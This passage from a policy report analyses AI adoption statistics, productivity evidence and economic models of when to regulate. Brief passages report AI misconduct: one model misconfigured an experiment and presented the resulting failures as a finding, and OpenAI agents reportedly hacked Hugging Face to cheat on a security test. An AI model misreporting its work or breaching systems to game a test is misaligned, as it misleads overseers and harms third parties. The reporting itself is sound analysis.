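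The speed may not stay constant either. The logit rose by 0.41 a year from November 2025 to 12 July 2026, and by 0.82 from 26 July to 4 October.

| Assumption | Half of firms | 80% of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed, no ceiling | December 2028 | September 2031 |
| Average speed, ceiling of 60% | December 2029 | Never |
| Slower speed of November 2025 to July 2026 | June 2029 | October 2032 |
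| Faster speed since late July 2026 | February 2028 | October 2029 |

The faster speed is somewhat doubtful because it began just when the Census Bureau replaced its sample. All the readings from then until 4 October came from firms answering for the first time. The readings are also noisy. The national rate fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between two surveys in early 2026. If the true rate on 4 October was one point lower than the survey found, the average speed would be 0.44 and half of firms would be using AI in June 2029.

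Large firms will reach 50% adoption sooner than firms overall. If firms with at least 250 employees keep adopting AI at the pace they have since February, more than half of them will be using it by about spring 2027. A government that waits until half of all firms use AI will therefore write its rules well after most large employers have adopted it.

### Whether AI is spreading faster than the computer or the internet

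Bick, Blandin and Deming, who produced the 2024 worker figures, compared the adoption of generative AI with that of earlier technologies in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. They measured adoption of the personal computer and generative AI from the first mass-market product of each, IBM's PC in 1981 and ChatGPT in November 2022. For the internet, they measured from 1995, when it opened fully to commercial traffic.

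Two years after ChatGPT's release, nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI. The internet had reached about 20% after two years, and the PC about 20% after three. Appel and colleagues say the internet took around five years to reach the rate that AI reached in two. Use of generative AI at work had grown only about as fast as use of the PC.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the comparison with PCs ignores how many hours people use each technology and how much it costs to start. IBM's first PC cost more than $1,500 in 1981, so buying one was a serious commitment for a family, while someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe can do so for free and may not use it again.

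ChatGPT also reached people through phones and internet connections they already had. Its speed is partly due to the earlier, slower spread of the two technologies in the comparison, so fast adoption doesn't prove that AI is more useful than the PC was. This matters less for planning policy, because the next AI product will also spread through existing phones and connections.

The result also depends on the starting date. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, an earlier language model, in June 2020. By that count, generative AI took more than four years to reach 40%, which is not much faster than the internet's five. But it would be unfair to move only AI's date, since universities had been using the internet for decades before 1995. Counting from each technology's first product for the general public is reasonable, but it measures how fast a finished product spreads and leaves out the years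 of development before it.

The claim is therefore well supported for people who have tried AI, but much less so for use at work, and it doesn't cover businesses at all. Four years after ChatGPT's release, three-quarters of American firms don't tell the Census Bureau that they use AI, although many of their employees evidently use it.

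## How deeply adopters use it and what changes

The Census Bureau counts a firm as an AI user whether one salesperson drafts adverts with a chatbot or the firm has rebuilt its whole operation around agents. To tell them apart, the bureau added questions to its fortnightly survey between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered, roughly one in ten of those asked. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the Census working paper that analyses the answers, suggests that most AI users are closer to the first kind of firm.

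Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), while production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. Employees also used generative AI for a narrow range of tasks. Among firms whose employees used it, 85% reported use for writing or editing, about half for finding information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents.

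Two-thirds of users said AI only helped people with tasks they still did themselves. Among firms that had handed whole tasks over to AI, 71% had done so for only a small number of tasks. 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their workforce.

Those staff cuts were more common among firms that used AI in many functions, such as marketing, support and billing, and had invested in their operations to support it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds no significant link between cuts and employees' use of AI for their own tasks, such as through a chatbot, once it accounts for both factors. The direction of cause is uncertain, because a company that already plans to cut staff may automate more widely to cope. Still, a government worried about jobs would learn more from the number of functions in which firms use AI than from the adoption rate.

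### ChatGPT inside organisations

A lab's own records are far more detailed than survey answers. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to track weekly messages, active users and output tokens at organisations that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large customers, between January 2024 and March 2026. The study links use to job titles for 1,764 organisations. For 973 of these, it also uses software to sort 8.7 million messages into 60 kinds of task.

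Three of the five authors work for OpenAI, and the other two are academics OpenAI paid as contractors. Their data exclude the API, personal accounts and rivals' products. A company that replaced ChatGPT with its own application built on OpenAI's API would therefore appear to use AI less, and one that moved its staff from Claude to ChatGPT would appear to use it more.

Total output tokens rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Output tokens for organisations that had adopted by June 2025 rose roughly fourfold, doubling about every four and a half months. If June's total is 1, these existing customers went from 1 to about 4 and newcomers added about 3, so each group accounted for about half of the growth.

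Token use grew faster in early 2026 among both old and new customers. The cause was probably something they shared, such as a better model, because organisations that started two years apart are unlikely to reach the same stage of learning in the same month. Agents don't explain the faster growth, because ChatGPT, not the coding agent Codex, produced the overwhelming majority of the tokens. Tokens also increase when a new model writes longer answers, so a fourfold rise in tokens may not mean that people asked four times as many questions.

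#### Which companies adopt

Chatterji and colleagues also matched a random sample of customers to the accounts of American public companies.

| Median in 2024 | ChatGPT Enterprise customers | Other public companies |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.3bn | $210m |
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 |
| Research and development | $113m | $10m |
| Market value | $5.0bn | $316m |

The companies in the right-hand column may well use Claude or Gemini. Even so, the differences are large and persist within industries. Companies in the top 5% of their industry by revenue were 11 percentage points more likely than the rest to adopt in a given year.

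By 2021, before ChatGPT existed, adopters had also spent more per employee on research and on selling and administration. The researchers treat that spending as a rough measure of a company's ability to find uses for a new technology and reorganise around it. The link between adoption and selling and administration spending is weaker and no longer statistically significant once they leave out technology and research-heavy sectors. If capable companies do adopt first and gain more, AI could widen the gap between them and their competitors even though everyone can buy the same models.

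Once they adopt ChatGPT, however, larger companies use it less per employee because a smaller share of their staff are active each week. Those who are active send about as many messages as active users elsewhere, so training existing users to do more wouldn't close the gap.

#### Who uses it, and for what

In the average organisation, managers and directors made up 24% of weekly active ChatGPT users six months after adoption, engineers and other technical staff 11%, and early-career workers and trainees 7%. The researchers don't know how many managers each organisation employs, so the 24% share could mean that nearly all managers use ChatGPT or that few do. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same organisation, while managers and executives sent fewer.

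In a given week, more than half of active users wrote documentation or other technical text with it, and nearly half did technical digital work. Smaller but still large groups used it for research, planning, legal questions or finance. Use varied less between industries than one might expect. Finance workers asked about tax more often than others did, but most of their messages were about writing, technical work and correspondence, like everyone else's.

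### Why programmers spend more

Anthropic's filing shows that most office workers' use brings a lab little revenue. Claude Enterprise users who don't write code bring in an average of less than $75 a month each, according to Rijo.

Even that is more than a keen chat user needs. A claims handler who has 20 exchanges a day, each with 1,500 tokens of input and 500 of output, would use about $7 of tokens in a 21-day working month at Opus 5.5's rates. An agent that costs $3.40 per claim could handle 22 claims for $75. A programmer who gives an agent ten jobs of that size every day would spend about $710 a month before any discount for re-read text. Spending therefore depends mostly on whether someone uses agents, and much less on how often they ask a chatbot for help.

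Programmers can use agents heavily because, as Menlo pointed out, an agent can verify its results when it works on software. Programmers can also undo a bad change before customers see it. An agent can't test a letter rejecting an insurance claim in the same way, so someone has to read it, and the insurer may not discover a mistake until the policyholder complains months later.

Programmers are also expensive. If one costs an employer $12,000 a month, an agent that costs $710 a month pays for itself by saving 6% of the programmer's time. Programmers can often install the agent themselves, without the permissions and committee approvals that a claims system needs.

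Office workers may follow programmers in delegating work to agents. Anthropic says that Claude Cowork, its agent for office tasks, gained users faster after its January 2026 preview than Claude Code had at the same point after its release. But average spending below $75 means that most office workers with access still use agents little or not at all. If they delegated work as programmers do, their spending could rise tenfold.

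### What executives say has changed

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 about their firms' use of AI and its effects. They found that 69% of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but for an average of only 1.5 hours.

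About 89% of respondents said AI had not affected their firm's productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years. More than 90% said it had not affected employment. These figures include firms that don't use AI. If every firm that reported a productivity effect was a user, about 16% of users had seen one.

Some of the others may have missed a small effect. Large American companies that use Claude spend less than 0.1% of their expenses on it. Even benefits worth ten times the price would be less than 1% of expenses, which an ordinary change in sales could easily hide. The answer choices were also coarse. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) presents the employment results with "less than 5%" as the choice next to "no impact", so an executive who suspected a change of 0.3% may well have chosen "no impact".

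The same executives expect more from the next three years:

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Change |
|---|---|
| Productivity | +1.4% |
| Output | +0.8% |
| Employment, according to executives | −0.7% |
| Employment, according to American employees | +0.5% |

Roughly half of the productivity gain would come from producing more and half from employing fewer people. The expected job losses across the four countries total about 1.75 million by 2028. American executives expect a productivity gain of 2.25%, which is above the average.

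Only 75% of executives expect their firms to be using AI within three years, compared with 69% whose firms already do. Most of the gain would therefore have to come from current users doing more with it.

### Why gains may come late

When a firm reorganises around a new technology, its staff spend time on testing, training and redesign that produces nothing to sell at first. Statistical agencies count purchased software as investment, but they mostly treat this staff time as an ordinary cost. Measured productivity can therefore fall while the firm is building something valuable, and rise later when that investment starts to raise output. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

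Suppose our insurer has 100 claims handlers who together settle 500 claims a day. For a year, ten of them stop settling claims and work on the new system. Then those ten return to claims, and the 100 handlers together settle 600 a day.

| | Before | Installation year | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims settled per day | 500 | 450 | 600 |
| Measured output per employee | 5.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Output per employee, counting the new system at cost | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

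The third row shows the value of the ten handlers' work on the system, measured by the 50 claims a day they would otherwise have settled. Measured productivity falls by 10% in the installation year, even though the staff work as productively as before and build something the firm will use for years.

The later gain is also slightly overstated, for the same reason. If the system lasts five years, its cost works out to ten claims a day, so the true gain is 90 claims a day rather than 100. The insurer's measured productivity would therefore be too low while it was investing and too high afterwards.

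The economy-wide productivity dip is deepest when many firms are reorganising at once. Chatterji and colleagues say most firms are at an early stage of "co-invention", their term for the process in which firms find uses for the technology, invest in what it needs to work well, and reorganise production around it. They warn against assuming that rapid adoption immediately transforms productivity.

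The mechanism is plausible, but people can use it to explain away almost any disappointing result by saying that the benefits are still to come. It also implies that firms reorganising heavily should be spending a lot of staff time on it, and that some should see productivity fall before it rises. Executives use AI for 1.5 hours a week, and their firms mostly use it in three functions or fewer, so these firms don't seem to be in the middle of a major reorganisation. At the end of 2025, most firms probably saw no effect because they had changed very little, and the J-curve is a better guide to what happens once firms start reorganising.

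### Work that is two-thirds right

Reorganisation is also slow because the models can't yet do many jobs without supervision. Epoch AI has tested this on its own work. In the October round of tests, six models each tried 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

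Epoch's staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other's work. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this counts as failure, since Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it. The models also tended to meet the easier requirements, so meeting 65% of them doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done.

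One failure was particularly hard to spot. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limits so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. A manager who read only the write-up might have believed this, and would have had to check the experiment itself to be sure.

The labour saved depends on how easily someone can find a model's mistakes. If a task takes a person ten hours, and the model's draft takes three hours to check and three to correct, the employer saves four hours but still needs the person. If checking the draft means repeating an experiment, the employer may save nothing.

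Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch ran the test again in November with newer models, and that none of the six met its standard for employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. If the two rounds are comparable, the score of Anthropic's best public model rose 17 points in about a month, while OpenAI's didn't improve. Two Claude models also met Epoch's lower standard for contractors at analysing a data centre.

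Eleven tasks at one small research organisation can't represent office work in general, and the staff who set the standard have an interest in finding themselves hard to replace. The test can also make the models look worse than they are, because dropping tasks once models can do them leaves only tasks they fail. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

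Results on freelance work are similar but have changed more over time. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project at least as well as the paid professional who originally did it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and that Fable 5 later met it on 15.8%. The projects include architecture, animation and 3D design, so the rate for ordinary office work may be quite different.

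In both tests, a model that improves from useless to nearly good enough still can't take over any more jobs than before. The next improvement may then remove the need for a person on many tasks at once. Employment could therefore change in jumps even if the models improve steadily.

### Slow diffusion or old surveys

The survey of executives and the Census Bureau's survey suggest that AI is widely but not deeply used, and that its effects will take years because firms change slowly. Both surveys found little effect on staffing, though they used different methods. Office users' low spending and the models' failures on Epoch's tasks also support this interpretation.

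The other reading is that the surveys took place too early to capture the important change. Both had finished by February 2026, when agent traffic overtook human traffic on OpenRouter. Growth in ChatGPT Enterprise use was speeding up at about the same time, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times its level a year earlier. A question about the previous three years also covers 2023 and 2024, when few firms had much to report. The surveys are therefore poor evidence about agents, although they are good evidence about chatbots.

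But using more tokens doesn't necessarily mean producing more output. Suppose AI saved a firm 0.2% of its labour in June 2025, and the saving grew as fast as existing customers' use of ChatGPT Enterprise. It would have reached 0.8% by March 2026, still too little for most executives to notice. At that pace it would reach 3.2% by December 2026, which would be hard to miss. Actual savings probably grow more slowly than token use, because people tend to start with the most valuable uses and because agents use many tokens on steps that produce nothing useful.

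So use can grow fast while its effects stay small, but only for a limited time. There is little outcome evidence from later in 2026 to show whether that period is ending. A July paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI didn't consistently match what later happened in their industries, according to TechInformed. This casts some doubt on executives' forecasts, though industry totals could also hide gains at the minority of firms that use AI heavily.

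The slow reading best fits the end of 2025. In late 2026, use is most likely deep in software development and at a minority of other firms, and shallow nearly everywhere else. A new survey could test this if executives were asked about the past year instead of the past three, with separate questions about agents. If firms that have used agents heavily throughout 2026 still report no change in output or staffing, the rise in token use will have been a poor guide to economic change.

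## Whether to regulate early or wait: the arguments

A government that regulates a technology early has to guess what harm it will do, but if it waits, the technology may become too deeply built into daily life to change. David Collingridge described this dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time people can see the need, he added, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

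Regulating later is harder partly for political reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that by the time a technology's risks are clear, groups with an interest in keeping it have formed and obstruct controls.

Both problems have already arisen with AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that AI companions, and the harm that flattering chatbots do to some users, surprised most observers, while harms that many people had predicted, such as AI manipulating elections, had not appeared. Changing course can also be slow. One federal office blocked Claude in an afternoon, but the Pentagon, whose contractors had built it into military software, gave itself 180 days to stop using it.

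Collingridge advised favouring technologies that people can still correct after a mistake. Economists have since tried to work out how fast a society should adopt a technology that it may not be able to correct.

### Two models that disagree about waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes the formal case for adopting a new technology slowly. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might turn out to be harmful. If it does, some of the sectors already using it can't switch back, and the damage they do grows as the technology improves. Society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. So sectors should adopt gradually, starting with those that could do the least damage.

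In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans instead assumes that harms come to light only when people use the technology. Under that assumption, a government that delays adoption for a year learns nothing about the harms in that time.

Suppose a government has to decide whether insurers may let AI agents settle claims without human review. It can allow this now or in a year, and only the next two years count. The agents save $10 million a year. There is a 20% chance that they have a hidden flaw, which would do $40 million of damage a year, for a net loss of $30 million a year. If the government knows about the flaw after one year, it bans the agents, provided it still can.

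| Expected gain over two years | Time alone reveals the flaw | Only use reveals the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Government can undo adoption | Allow now $10m, wait $8m | Allow now $10m, wait $2m |
| Government can't undo adoption | Allow now $4m, wait $8m | Allow now $4m, wait $2m |

Acemoglu and Lensman's case is at the bottom left. Allowing the agents now gains $20 million if they are safe and loses $60 million if they aren't, for an average gain of $4 million. Waiting gives up the first year's gain, but the government then knows whether the agents are safe, so it has an 80% chance of gaining $10 million and no risk of loss. Gans' case is at the top right. A ban after one year limits the loss to $30 million, so allowing the agents now gains $10 million on average. If the government waits, it faces the same risk a year later, with only one year left to benefit.

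In this example, changing either assumption alone reverses Acemoglu and Lensman's result. In the bottom-right case, partial adoption is better than either full adoption or none. Gans assumes that the chance of spotting the flaw equals the share of the market using the technology. On that assumption, the government does best by allowing agents to handle two-thirds of claims in the first year, which is worth about $4.7 million. It learns most of what it would from full adoption and loses less if the technology turns out to be flawed.

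A government rarely knows in advance whether it will be able to withdraw a technology. If time alone reveals a flaw, waiting is the better choice when the chance of being unable to withdraw the technology exceeds one in three. That chance rises with adoption because interest groups form around the technology.

Gans found that even a pessimist may want to adopt early. If the chance of a flaw were 30%, a single year of use would lose $2 million on average. But allowing the agents now, with the option of a ban, would still gain $5 million over two years. In general, early adoption is worthwhile when the probability of harm, *μ*, meets this condition:

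*μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*)

Here *b* is the yearly benefit, *d* the yearly damage and *δ* the value of next year's money compared with this year's. (The statement of the result in Gans' draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the proof gives a plus.) With the figures above and *δ* equal to 1, the limit is 40%. If the flaw did $100 million of damage a year, the limit would fall to about 18%, and a government that thought the chance was 20% should not run the experiment. Learning by doing is a poor method for harms so large that society could not tolerate even one occurrence.

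#### Forty or sixty years

To illustrate their model, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be stuck with it, and each sector's damage would be one to five times its output. Under these assumptions, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt the technology fully if it adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

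Their formula implies that the safest sectors should start using the better technology sooner, after about nine years instead of 18, but that the most dangerous sectors should wait longer. They should wait because faster growth makes the damage grow faster too, and because it makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison.

These dates depend heavily on the assumption that a stuck sector does damage forever. If society could repair the sector after ten years, the case for delay would be much weaker. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that when the damage is smaller than the benefit, faster growth means adoption should be faster too. They acknowledge that early use could help society learn, and that faster adoption can be right if rules prevent misuse.

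Their point about private incentives depends less on the numbers. A firm adopts too early if other people bear part of the harm, and the most harmful sectors may adopt first. They suggest a tax on use, or a "regulatory sandbox" that lets low-damage sectors adopt freely and bars the others from adopting until a set date.

#### Which kind of learning applies

Neither assumption about learning fits every danger from AI. Before any customer had Mythos Preview, testers discovered in the laboratory that it could break into software. But people learned how AI companions affect lonely users only after many such users had them.

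Schools are a harder case. Acemoglu and Lensman use them as an example of irreversibility, because a government may be unable to get chatbots out of secondary education even after finding that they harm learning. Gans uses them to show the limits of testing, since a short trial might find that pupils lose motivation but miss the later benefit of personal tuition. If both are right, schools belong at the bottom right of the table, where the best policy is a large but partial trial, because giving every pupil a chatbot would leave the government with no comparison group and little chance of reversing the decision.

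### A simulation that favours starting early

Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, finds that starting to regulate a year earlier cuts the "social burden" of unregulated AI by 64.2%, while putting the rules into effect in one year instead of two cuts it by only 30.3%.

Kim represents the spread of the technology, *S*, and the coverage of the rules, *I*, as S-shaped curves that run from 0 to 1. The burden is the gap between them, added up over 15 years:

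*H* = ∫ max(*S* − *I*, 0) d*t*

Kim counts time from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The rules follow the timetable of the European Union's AI Act. They begin to take effect after 1.67 years and phase in over the next two, so they reach the halfway mark at 2.67 years. The technology reaches its halfway mark after only one year. Kim bases the technology's speed on an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every six months.

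The six-month doubling looks like the driving assumption, but Kim's equations give almost the same answer without it.

| Assumption | Start a year earlier | Halve the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Kim's original | 64% | 30% |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 61% | 31% |
| Doubling every 12 months | 60% | 22% |
| Technology halfway after two years | 95% | 40% |
| Technology halfway after five years | No burden to cut | No burden to cut |

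When one S-curve stays ahead of another throughout, the area between them equals the distance between their halfway marks. In Kim's baseline that distance is 1.67 years. Starting a year earlier moves the rules' halfway mark by a full year, or 60% of the distance. Cutting a year from the rollout moves it by half a year, or 30%, because half the rules are in place by the middle of the rollout. Subtraction therefore gives nearly the same result as the simulation, and the early start has the advantage because it moves the halfway mark twice as far.

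The date when the technology reaches its halfway mark matters much more than the doubling time. Training compute can double without a single firm adopting AI, but Kim assumes that it translates fully into social impact to simulate the greatest possible pressure. Census Bureau figures suggest that half of American firms will be using AI about six years after ChatGPT's launch, rather than one. Putting that slower curve into Kim's model removes about 95% of the original burden, because most of the rules would be in place before most firms adopted AI.

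The model also assumes that every early rule is correct and costs nothing, which leaves out the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on. Kim warns that the percentages illustrate a tendency and aren't predictions, and suggests starting with guidelines that a government can change later. That advice is sensible, but the 64% figure gives no further support for it.

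### Decades or months

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known argument against regulating early. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. A company first has to turn a model into a useful product. People then have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. A better model does not by itself speed up the later steps.

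In their guide to the essay, they argue that "deployment is not diffusion". OpenAI can release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. In 2024, about 12% of American doctors said they had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, compared with 11% the year before. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the last century, even though the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

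This gives governments time, and Narayanan and Kapoor want them to use it to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They think drastic measures meant to contain a superintelligence would do damage if AI turned out to be an ordinary, though very powerful, technology. Narayanan's World Bank slides on *AI as Normal Technology* summarize the advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion."

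One of their examples also shows that a barrier to adoption can fall quickly. Use of the reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to reason, even though users hadn't changed their habits and no organisation had redesigned its work. Some apparently slow human adaptation is probably due to poor product design, which a lab can fix in one release.

#### The case that institutions can't keep up

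The opposing argument is based more on what models can do than on who uses them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes in half of attempts. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

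If that pace continued through a two-year rollout like the one in Kim's model, the time horizon would grow about a hundredfold, to around 2,700 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. If a legislature began drafting rules with today's models in mind, the finished rules would apply to systems that nobody had tried when drafting began.

The pace has also lasted longer than some close observers expected. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculated the same pace, with time horizons growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

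But the measure covers less than people often assume. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the tasks are in software engineering, while many who share the graph take it to mean that AI will soon replace a large proportion of office workers. If a model succeeds half the time on a 27-hour task, someone also has to check which attempts succeeded. And a law doesn't go out of date each time the horizon doubles. A duty to report serious incidents works equally well for agents that can do one-hour tasks and those that can do 100-hour tasks, but a rule that names a particular ability or sets a fixed technical threshold goes out of date much faster.

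Exponential growth is a more direct problem for anyone who has to check what AI produces. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) models human reviewers whose capacity grows by a fixed amount each year while their workload grows by a fixed percentage. The workload always exceeds their capacity eventually. If it grows 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by only 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the workload delays it by 11.4 years. If the workload doubled every four and a half months, as existing customers' use of ChatGPT Enterprise did, doubling the number of reviewers would delay that point by only four and a half months.

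The result depends on people doing the reviewing. *Flow-by-Flow* allows for AI tools that make each reviewer faster, but only up to a limit. If AI reviewers could take on work as fast as other AI systems produced it, a backlog need not form. Someone would then have to check the AI reviewers, though checking a sample of their work might be enough. An institution with a fixed number of inspectors still faces a backlog, which will form sooner if its workload grows with use than if it grows with the number of firms.

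#### How the argument moved in 2026

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of the case for slow change. He observed that three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. But he worried about what would happen if Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong, and cited a forecast by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who gave a 60% chance that AI would be improving itself by 2028.

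In their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan separate two arguments that readers had often confused. They say their view of jobs depends on how slowly AI spreads through organisations, while their view of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. They accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything.

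Other critics accept the same half of the argument. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks that the two are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

Narayanan has also become more explicit about what would prove the theory wrong. The original essay barely discussed recursive self-improvement, in which models build better models, and argued that researchers were nowhere close to it. A footnote in the later guide said the whole theory was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happened. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the theory "unless and until" there was a break with the past, such as self-improvement, and said people should take that possibility seriously. He still argued that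 no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Less than four months later, Anthropic told investors that the break might be close. Its amended share prospectus warned that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, according to *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in a prospectus, so the warning isn't a forecast. But Anthropic is unlikely to have added it if its researchers thought the threshold was far off.

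### Using the interval before an ability spreads

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, proposes a middle course between restricting early and waiting. When a lab first shows that a model can do something dangerous, the ability is usually expensive and few people have it. Later it becomes cheap and common. Toner calls the period in between the "adaptation buffer". *Helen Toner*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, describes it as society's critical window for getting ready.

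Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, contrasts this with trying to keep dangerous abilities out of most people's hands permanently. She calls her approach "more realistic" and "less authoritarian". Two years before Mythos, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) made a related case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, arguing that controlling which systems exist and who gets them becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that such controls also block useful work.

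The buffer is short because open models trail the best public ones by only months. Our insurer could install a security update in that time, but a hospital that depends on old scanners whose maker no longer issues updates would need years to replace them. Any defence that takes longer than the buffer has to begin before anyone has demonstrated the ability it guards against. As Collingridge warned, nobody can be sure at that stage that the defence will be needed.

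Encryption is a current example. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that American security agencies issued a joint statement in early December 2026 on recent advances in cryptography. The agencies and eight companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, urged a rapid move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Organisations can start at once because researchers had already developed this encryption to counter a different threat. Without that earlier work, people would have learned of the danger but had no way to deal with it.

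Kapoor and Narayanan want similar preparation against biological attacks. An attacker who gets instructions from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make DNA to order could screen orders better, and governments could track access to dangerous materials. These measures would work whether the attacker used AI or a textbook.

One weakness of the plan is that resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and software makers to act together. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government isn't known for being good at this, and they call its record so far underwhelming. Restriction needs far less coordination; the Commerce Department, for example, took Fable 5 off the market with one letter.

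The other weak point is the assumption that governments will let dangerous abilities spread after a period of preparation. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that they won't. American officials accepted the release of Fable 5 only after long negotiations, and only because Anthropic could show that its classifiers would refuse dangerous requests. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't offer that assurance. If Leicht is right, governments won't have long to choose between resilience and restriction, and a government that hasn't used the buffer to prepare will ban open models because it has nothing else ready.

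In practice, each approach depends on the other. A restricted release gives defenders a few months, but that time is of little use unless somebody has already paid for the defence. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves see some value in testing models before release, because it gives defenders more time.

### Which speed matters for which harm

Much of the disagreement about timing comes from people measuring the speed of different things. People who study jobs look at firms and expect change to take decades, while people who study hacking look at models and expect it to take months. Both may be right about their own subject.

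| Harm | What has to happen first | Speed to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread job losses | Many firms reorganise their work around AI | Adoption and intensity of use |
| A serious cyberattack or biological attack | One capable attacker gets access | How soon the ability becomes cheap or open |
| A lab losing control of its own model | The lab trains and runs the model | Progress inside the lab |

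Slow adoption gives governments time to observe job losses. They can also introduce many remedies, such as unemployment pay and retraining, after the first signs of harm. This is close to Gans' argument for learning through use, although a worker who loses a career at 55 can't undo the loss.

The risk of a serious attack depends very little on how many firms use AI, because one attacker could download a model that finds unknown flaws in a hospital's software. Publishing a model's weights is also the clearest case of an irreversible step, and testing can reveal many of these abilities before release. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for waiting works best when a step is irreversible and testing can reveal the danger beforehand.

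Policymakers who wait for a model's first customer will be too late to address dangers that arise inside the lab. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's risks arise when companies deploy it, not when they develop it. This fits the Hugging Face case only if "deploy" includes a lab running a model for its own purposes. Under that definition, the slow spread of AI among customers gives no protection against such risks.

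### Where the three categories break down

The first category is too slow for some economic harms. Shares in several software companies fell in early 2026 because investors feared what customers might do with agents, before many had done it. An employer can stop hiring trainees in expectation of tools it hasn't bought. A new insurer built around agents could also take business from a hundred older ones. Staff at the older firms would lose their jobs even though their employers had never adopted AI, and the surveyed adoption rate would be only about 1%.

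Some harms from use also do not depend on firms adopting AI. A chatbot can encourage a user's delusions, for example, without an employer having installed or approved it. People have taken up chatbots much faster than companies have, so harms to individual users can become common long before most companies have changed how they work. Regulators who wait for business adoption would miss these harms.

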